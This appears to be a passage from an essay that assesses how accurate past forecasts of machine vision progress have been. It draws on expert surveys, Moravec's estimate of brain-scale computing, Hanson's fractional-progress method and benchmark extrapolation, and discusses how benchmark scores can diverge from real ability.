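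These figures show that the advice was bad, but they are weaker evidence about the prediction. Hospitals could need more radiologists even if software read every scan better, because radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the result. Software that speeds up reading may also lead doctors to order more scans. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo radiologist who helped build such software and now spends 15 to 30 minutes less on each kidney image.

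Hinton's five-year forecast was arguably right for one narrow task. In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported that their program had outperformed all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms. Such a test uses selected past cases and one type of scan, whereas Hinton had spoken about radiologists in general.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together. The article gives no deadline for this prediction, so it will be even harder to check than the 2016 one.

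If "completely obvious" meant a 95% chance within five years, Hinton's Brier score would be 0.90, close to the worst possible. His remark about ten years suggests that he was less certain than he sounded, and a stated probability would have made this clear.

### A scorecard for military forecasts

Single cases like these can't show how often long-range forecasts come true. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, extracted 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five authors writing in the 1990s, one of whom had written a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. A forecast counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, someone had successfully tested a complete system, put it on sale or brought it into use, even experimentally.

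The average score was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, and those about sensors scored highest, at 0.95. The 43 forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 if half marks count as failures). Similarly, an earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found that about 80% were correct for computers and communications, and less than half in other fields. The study suggested that steady trends in the power and cost of computers had made them easier to predict.

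Several of the 81 statements concern machine vision. One is that a system will use automated target recognition, and another is that an unmanned sensor will process its data on board and recognize targets. Neither specifies a required accuracy, so Project Maven's reported 60% success at identifying tanks would satisfy the first, as would a system that was right only in good weather. The high scores therefore show that the authors knew which kinds of machine would exist, but not that they knew how well those machines would recognize targets.

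The method was generous in other ways. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess and removed the authors' caveats, so a forecast that something was possible became a forecast that it would exist. They also acknowledge not counting important technologies that all five authors missed.

A stricter study, by Shannon Fye and colleagues in 2013, found that only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Much of the gap between this figure and Kott and Perconti's 76% may come from how the two studies treat dates. Fye's team required an event to happen close to the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast's length. Suppose someone in 1990 predicted a device for 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Fye's team would count this 30-year forecast as a failure, because the device had to appear between 2011 and 2029. Kott and Perconti would count it as a success, because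 the device existed by 2020. Forecasters seem to be much better at predicting what will exist by a distant date than at predicting when it will arrive, which is what a development range has to do.

### Whether narrow forecasts do better

One would expect forecasts for narrow, specified tasks to be more accurate than those for general vision. The individual cases support this only in part:

| Forecast | Left out, besides a probability | Outcome |
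|---|---|---|
| Papert, 1966: naming tools and cups by August | Accuracy | Probably missed |
| Gevarter, 1982: 90% of visual inspection by 1992 | Accuracy, conditions | Missed |
| Gevarter, 1982: general vision a decade or more away | Accuracy, conditions, latest year | Correct |
| DARPA, 1983: 80 km/h on roads by 1990 | Reliability | A year late |
| DARPA, 1983: reconnaissance by 1992 | Accuracy | Missed |
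| NIST, early 2000s: road driving in 15 years | Safety, conditions | Close, with more effort than assumed |
| Ford, 2016: driverless taxis in mapped areas in 2021 | Safety | Missed by Ford, achieved by Waymo |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | Safety, conditions | Missed |
| Hinton, 2016: better than radiologists in 5–10 years | Task, measure | Missed, by his own account of the timing |

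DARPA's speed goals are the clearest evidence that narrow forecasts were more accurate, since they did much better than its goal for reconnaissance. Papert's August goal is evidence against this, because it concerned a short list of objects and still appears to have been far too optimistic. The prediction that stereo vision would be practical by 1984 was also narrow, and it missed by about six years for vehicles. The cautious forecast for general vision was correct. Optimism seems to have caused more of the errors than generality did.

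Each narrow task in inspection and radiology may be feasible, but the worst forecasts about those fields also covered thousands of such tasks at once. The 90% forecast depended on factories buying the machines too, and a machine that works can still cost more than it saves. Musk likewise extrapolated from a car that could drive itself some of the time to a million that needed no driver. Someone who sees a machine succeed at one task can easily underestimate the remaining work, a mistake Malik calls the fallacy of the successful first step.

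The better forecasts were mostly about a first working system in favourable conditions. DARPA's vehicle had to reach a certain speed on a suitable road, and the military forecasts of the 1990s required only one example of each machine anywhere in the world. Waymo's taxis would have met a forecast about mapped city streets years before they could meet one about all roads.

Details that add requirements make a forecast less likely to come true. If a forecast has four independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is only 41%. Ford's announcement failed partly because it specified the company and the design of the car as well as the task. Details that limit where a system has to work make success more likely. Both kinds of detail make a forecast easier to check.

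These cases are also a biased sample. People still quote the summer project and Hinton's remark because both seem so wrong, while hardly anyone remembers a dull forecast that came true. The list illustrates how forecasts go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do. It also contains few forecasts of when general vision will arrive, as opposed to when it won't, so there is little basis for judging how accurate such forecasts are.

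## Forecasts from surveys, computing power and benchmark trends

Most people who predict when a vision system will arrive don't show how they got the date. Four methods make the steps explicit, so it is easier to see where a forecast might go wrong: comparing computers with the brain, asking researchers how far their field has come, asking them for dates, and extrapolating test scores.

### Comparing computers with the brain

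Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought slow computers were the main thing holding AI back. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. He started from the retina because it detects edges and motion, as robot vision programs did.

1. The retina handles about ten images a second, each with about a million points.
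2. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

Personal computers were then approaching a billion instructions a second. They had to become 100,000 times faster, which is about 17 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that would take 25 years, until 2023. Moravec himself forecast that cheap machines would be fast enough in the 2020s.

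Moravec was right about the hardware. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a $1,999 graphics card that performs about 100 trillion operations a second. These operations aren't quite the same as the instructions he counted, but few forecasts made 27 years ahead come this close.

Even large mistakes about the brain change the forecast date fairly little. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons instead of volume lowers the target by a factor of 100. That is fewer than seven doublings of computing power, which makes the date ten years earlier. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 review of such estimates for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, which corresponds to a spread of about 20 years in the date.

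Moravec didn't give a separate figure for vision. If a quarter of the brain's computing serves vision, the target falls to 25 trillion instructions a second, and the forecast date moves only three years earlier. By this estimate, cheap hardware for human-level vision has existed for several years.

The obvious objection to forecasting from computing power is that a fast enough computer still needs the right program. Around 2000, ordinary computers could match the retina by Moravec's measure, but recognizing everyday objects in photographs took another decade and a different method. Moravec himself allowed some time for programming. In 1999 he expected robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040, well after he expected the hardware. He also expected that by 2010 robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard, running on 5 billion instructions a second, would dust and take out the rubbish.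 Desktop processors passed that speed well before 2010, but no such robot was on sale.

Running a brain-sized program is also different from training one. A brain that performs 100 trillion operations a second would perform about 1.6 × 10²² in its first five years. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, over a thousand times as many. Much of that training was on text, but even Gemini 3 Pro, a much later model, did worse than six-year-olds on BabyVision's puzzles, so a lack of computing power was evidently not the only obstacle.

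One argument for the method is that faster computers help people find the right program. Neural networks were decades old by 2012, when two graphics cards made it practical to train a large one on ImageNet. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how much slower the previous decade's progress would have been with half as much of any one of five inputs. Their answers implied that cheaper computing was the most important, though they thought all five had contributed substantially.

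Moravec's method is therefore better at showing when the computing power for human-level vision will become affordable than when such vision will arrive. It also doesn't set a firm earliest date for narrow systems, because they can need far less computing power than a brain, as the Munich team's car did.

### Asking how far a field has come

In 2012, Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, began asking people with about 20 years in a field how much of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered in that time. This method needs no theory of the brain. Hanson explains in *AI Progress Estimate* that he wanted them to judge the field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because otherwise they could pick out, in hindsight, the areas that had done well.

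One of them was Timothy Meese, who studies early vision in humans. In 2014 he estimated about 5% in 20 years, and thought that progress was slowing. At a constant rate,

total time = 20 years / 0.05 = 400 years

Twenty of those years had passed, which leaves 380 and points to 2394. A continuing slowdown would make it later still.

Meese studies human vision, so he may have been judging how well scientists understand it rather than making a forecast about machines. Either way, this is one person's answer.

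The *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, compiled by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, shows that the other answers Hanson collected ranged from less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand to 20% for processing language. In constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as timetabling, machines had passed people before the 20 years began. The median answer implied that human-level AI would take 372 years from 2020.

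A larger survey, run by AI Impacts in 2016, gave a very different result. It asked machine learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered since they started. An answer of eight years and 20% implies 40 years in total, with 32 left. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056, across 107 usable answers. Respondents named areas including computer vision, image processing and visual perception, but there is no separate estimate for them.

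Experience explains part of the gap. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their area implied a median of 24 years, compared with 86 years for those with at least ten and 142 years for the eight people with at least 20. Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years of experience.

One would expect this if progress were speeding up, as 67% of the 2016 respondents thought it was. Suppose the share of the distance covered doubles every four years and has now reached 5%. A researcher who arrived 20 years ago has seen almost all of that 5%, and the formula gives a total of about 400 years. One who arrived four years ago has seen half of it, and the formula gives about 160. They agree on the facts, but both estimates are too long, because going from 5% to 100% takes only 4.3 more doublings, or about 17 years.

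A constant rate of progress would also be hard to sustain if progress keeps depending on growth in computing. The computing available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson's first question. If each 20 years of progress at the old pace requires another thousandfold increase, 372 years would require about a 10⁵⁶-fold increase. All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could not power that much ordinary computation. Someone who thinks progress is limited more by ideas than by computing can reject this argument, but would then have to predict how fast new ideas will arrive.

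The deeper problem is that there is no agreed unit of progress. Suppose a system's error rate has fallen from 40% to 10% in ten years, and the human error rate is 1%. The system has covered 30 of the 39 percentage points, or 77%, and would match people in three more years at the same pace. If progress is measured in halvings of the error rate instead, it has covered two of about 5.3, or 38%, and needs almost 17 more years. Both units are defensible, but the second is closer to Malik's experience that the last few per cent take longest.

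In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015), Katja Grace, who ran the AI Impacts surveys, lists reasons why the answers Hanson collected implied centuries, while researchers who were asked directly for a date usually said 30 or 40 years. People tend to be too optimistic about their own projects, which would be a reason to trust Hanson's indirect question more. But he asked it in conversation, and the answers agreed with his own view. Grace also allowed that estimates of the fraction covered might be meaningless.

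The method's record on language suggests that its forecasts can be badly misleading. Claire Cardie's answer of 20% in 2013, the most hopeful from a field that still had some way to go, implied another 80 years. ChatGPT appeared nine years later, when the formula implied that the field had covered only another 9% of the distance. Meese's answer implies just 3% more between 2014 and 2026. That seems too little for machine vision, however progress is measured, because in those years networks learned to name objects, outline them and answer questions about them.

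### Asking researchers for dates

The AI Impacts surveys also asked directly for dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, which had 352 respondents, all of whom had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Further rounds followed in 2022 and 2023, the last with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues.

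For each milestone, half the respondents gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave its chance of being feasible within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

An average like this can hide disagreement. If one researcher gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2030 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, so 2030 becomes the median date although neither researcher thinks the odds are even.

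Three of the 32 milestones in the first survey concern vision:

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object | 2020 | 2025 | Met by 2021 |
| Recognizing an object in real scenes after one labelled picture | 2024 or 2025 | 2027 | Not established |
| Rebuilding a scene from a short video and showing it from a very different angle | 2026 or 2028 | 2027 | Largely met |

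The earlier 2016 dates and all the 2022 dates come from Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded the forecasts. The later 2016 dates come from the averaged curves of Grace and colleagues, which gave 9.4 years for the single picture and 11.6 for the video. In 2023, researchers expected all three milestones within ten years.

The first milestone requires a program trained on labelled pictures of some kinds of object to group pictures of other kinds correctly, but sets no minimum accuracy. Alexander counts it as achieved in 2021.

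The second is stricter and requires a system that has seen one picture of a platypus, for example, to recognize platypuses in nature photographs as well as a typical person can. Current multimodal models can often do something like this when given a reference picture along with a question. But they have almost certainly seen platypuses in training, so a fair test needs objects that are new to them. SAM 3 scored low on specialized pictures even after training on ten examples instead of one, which gives some reason to doubt that current models would pass such a test. SAM 3 dates from 2025, though, and newer models may do much better.

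One of Alexander's tables lists the third milestone as achieved in 2021, while two others list it as open. Both readings are defensible. In 2020 researchers at Berkeley and Google introduced neural radiance fields, in which a network learns the colour and density at each point of a scene from many photographs and can then draw the scene from new positions. This works well for surfaces that the camera saw, but the survey's example is a walk through a house along a very different path from the one filmed, which passes things the camera missed. Marble, released in November 2025 by Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, builds a three-dimensional scene from a video or a picture and generates the missing parts. The result can look realistic without being the same house, though a person who had seen only the video would also have to guess at those parts.

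The 2016 forecasts therefore look fairly accurate, while in 2022 researchers gave a future date for at least one milestone that had already been reached. Alexander found the same pattern across all 32 milestones. By his count, the 2016 forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one milestone fell outside the 90% range. Of the milestones forecast in 2022, nine had arrived or were about to arrive earlier than researchers expected, and eight of those fell outside the 90% range.

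Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. A mildly optimistic researcher could say "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022. If researchers had done only this, every date would have moved by six years between the surveys, whereas none would have moved if they had learned nothing and kept their original dates. The median date moved by three years, and the three vision dates moved by 4.5, 3 and 1. The 2016 group may have been lucky that medium-sized numbers turned out to be right.

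A later check of the 2016 forecasts gave them a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar survey from 2019, in which researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would beat people at a standard set of Atari games by 2024. DeepMind announced a program that did so within six months of the survey.

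Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to group unfamiliar objects, the typical answer was 2020. When it asked for the chance of this happening by 2026, the typical answer was also 50%. The two wordings put the same 50% chance about six years apart.

None of the milestones is human-level vision, but the surveyed researchers also forecast when machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes every visual task workers do, so a consistent researcher can't expect those to take longer. In 2023 the average forecast gave machines a 10% chance of reaching this level on every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

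But the same survey put a 50% chance of automating every occupation at 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so this date should be close to 2047. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have read the questions differently, for example by thinking about adoption instead of feasibility. Even so, a gap of almost 70 years makes 2047 a weak basis for any plan.

### Extrapolating benchmark scores

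Benchmark forecasts predict a score that anyone can check instead of a vaguely defined ability. The forecaster collects past scores on a fixed test, chooses a curve to fit them and extends it to estimate a future score or the date when a given score will be reached.

The choice of curve can matter as much as the data. On CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the best accuracy under a strong attack was 66.6% in June 2022 and 73.7% in April 2024. People would get roughly 90%. A straight line through the two scores reaches 90% in mid-2028. Scores can't rise for ever, so forecasters often use an S-shaped curve instead, which makes a straight line when one plots

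ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of correct answers. This quantity rose from 0.69 to 1.03 and has to reach 2.20, which at the same pace takes until 2030. Two scores are too few for a serious forecast, but more of them from the same period wouldn't settle which curve is right.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores on four benchmarks, including this one. They competed on the Hypermind platform for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark, and gave probability distributions for the end of June in each of the next four years. The other vision benchmark was Something Something v2, which tests whether a program can identify what people are doing with objects in short videos, such as putting one thing behind another. The remaining two were MATH, a set of math competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice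 exam questions in many subjects.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |

Progress was slightly faster than forecast in video recognition and slightly slower in resistance to attack, but both results were within the forecasters' 90% ranges. Progress on mathematics and exam questions was much faster than forecast, and both results were outside those ranges.

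The vision forecasts did better, although two benchmarks over one year can't show that vision is more predictable. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the forecast would have looked good. Low scores on a new test leave room for this kind of jump, including in vision, as the rapid rise on BabyVision showed.

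Progress on the two vision benchmarks has also been slow since then. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack passed the level forecast for June 2022 in early 2023, about eight months late. On Something Something v2, Meta reported 77.3% for a new model in June 2025, only two points above the best score of three years earlier. That small gain is weak evidence of how much video understanding improved, because much of the field had moved on to models that answer open questions about videos, and few people were still trying to beat the benchmark.

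A year later, Steinhardt (2023) returned to the contest in *AI forecasting two years in*, grading only the mathematics and exam forecasts and comparing several groups. The open forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt did best, followed by AI experts in a separate tournament, then that tournament's "superforecasters", people with strong records on other subjects. The Hypermind forecasters came last. Steinhardt had thought a year earlier that experts would do worse than general forecasters. He suspected that these experts did better than he had expected partly because they put in more effort. They wrote down probabilities and had some money at stake, while the experts he had in mind earlier were making casual remarks in hallways.

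More recent forecasts have mostly been about abilities other than vision. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey designed largely to track whether AI is moving toward automating AI research. Company leaders still make predictions that depend on vision. In July 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla, whose cars drive by camera, would probably offer autonomous rides to about half of the US population by the end of the year. At that point, Tesla was carrying passengers only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with employees in the cars. Musk was forecasting five months ahead for a project he runs, though the outcome depended on permits and staffing as well as vision.

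### When a system passes the test but lacks the ability

Forecasters use benchmarks because they are easy to check, but users want the ability that a benchmark is meant to measure. Networks beat a practised human annotator on ImageNet between 2015 and 2017. Someone who predicted this in 2012 would have been right about ImageNet but could still have been at least a decade too early about human-level recognition. Many of the networks relied on texture, and small changes to a picture could fool them.

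A forecast of an ability therefore needs a second estimate, of how likely a system is to have the ability if it passes the test. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some model will match people on a visual benchmark by 2028, and thinks that a model which does so has a 40% chance of seeing as well as people on ordinary tasks of that kind. If the chance is 5% for models that fall short on the benchmark, the chance of having the ability by 2028 is

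0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.33

Most of the doubt here comes from the 40% figure, which can't be estimated from score trends. Evidence for it has to come from different tests. For example, models that did well on BabyVision also did fairly well on HumanSightBench, which was a reason to raise the figure.

The second estimate also tends to fall once developers target a benchmark, because they can train on similar questions, which raises the score more than the ability. Forecasters who extrapolate from results before that point may then predict a high score too late and the ability it is meant to measure too early.

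A benchmark can also understate a system's ability. Some attacks on CIFAR-10 change what a picture shows, so forecasters can't expect a score of 100% on this test. Slower progress as scores approach 90% may look like a loss of momentum when it is partly caused by these flawed images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues therefore argue for attacks that leave the picture's meaning intact.

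Once the best models pass a test, researchers usually write a harder one, and the forecast starts again from a low score. If people still find the new questions easy, the old test left out part of the ability, and the earlier forecast covered less of that ability than it seemed to. Critics often call the switch to a harder test moving the goalposts, and sometimes they are right, particularly when the new questions are hard for people as well.

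Forecasters could reduce the problem by predicting scores on a test that doesn't exist yet. They would fix the rules for writing the questions and recruiting people today, but the questions would be written in, say, 2029, without checking which ones models fail. Developers couldn't train on them, and the models' scores could be compared with those of a new group of people. Somebody would have to pay for the questions and the volunteers years after the forecast, which may be why forecasters usually use existing benchmarks.
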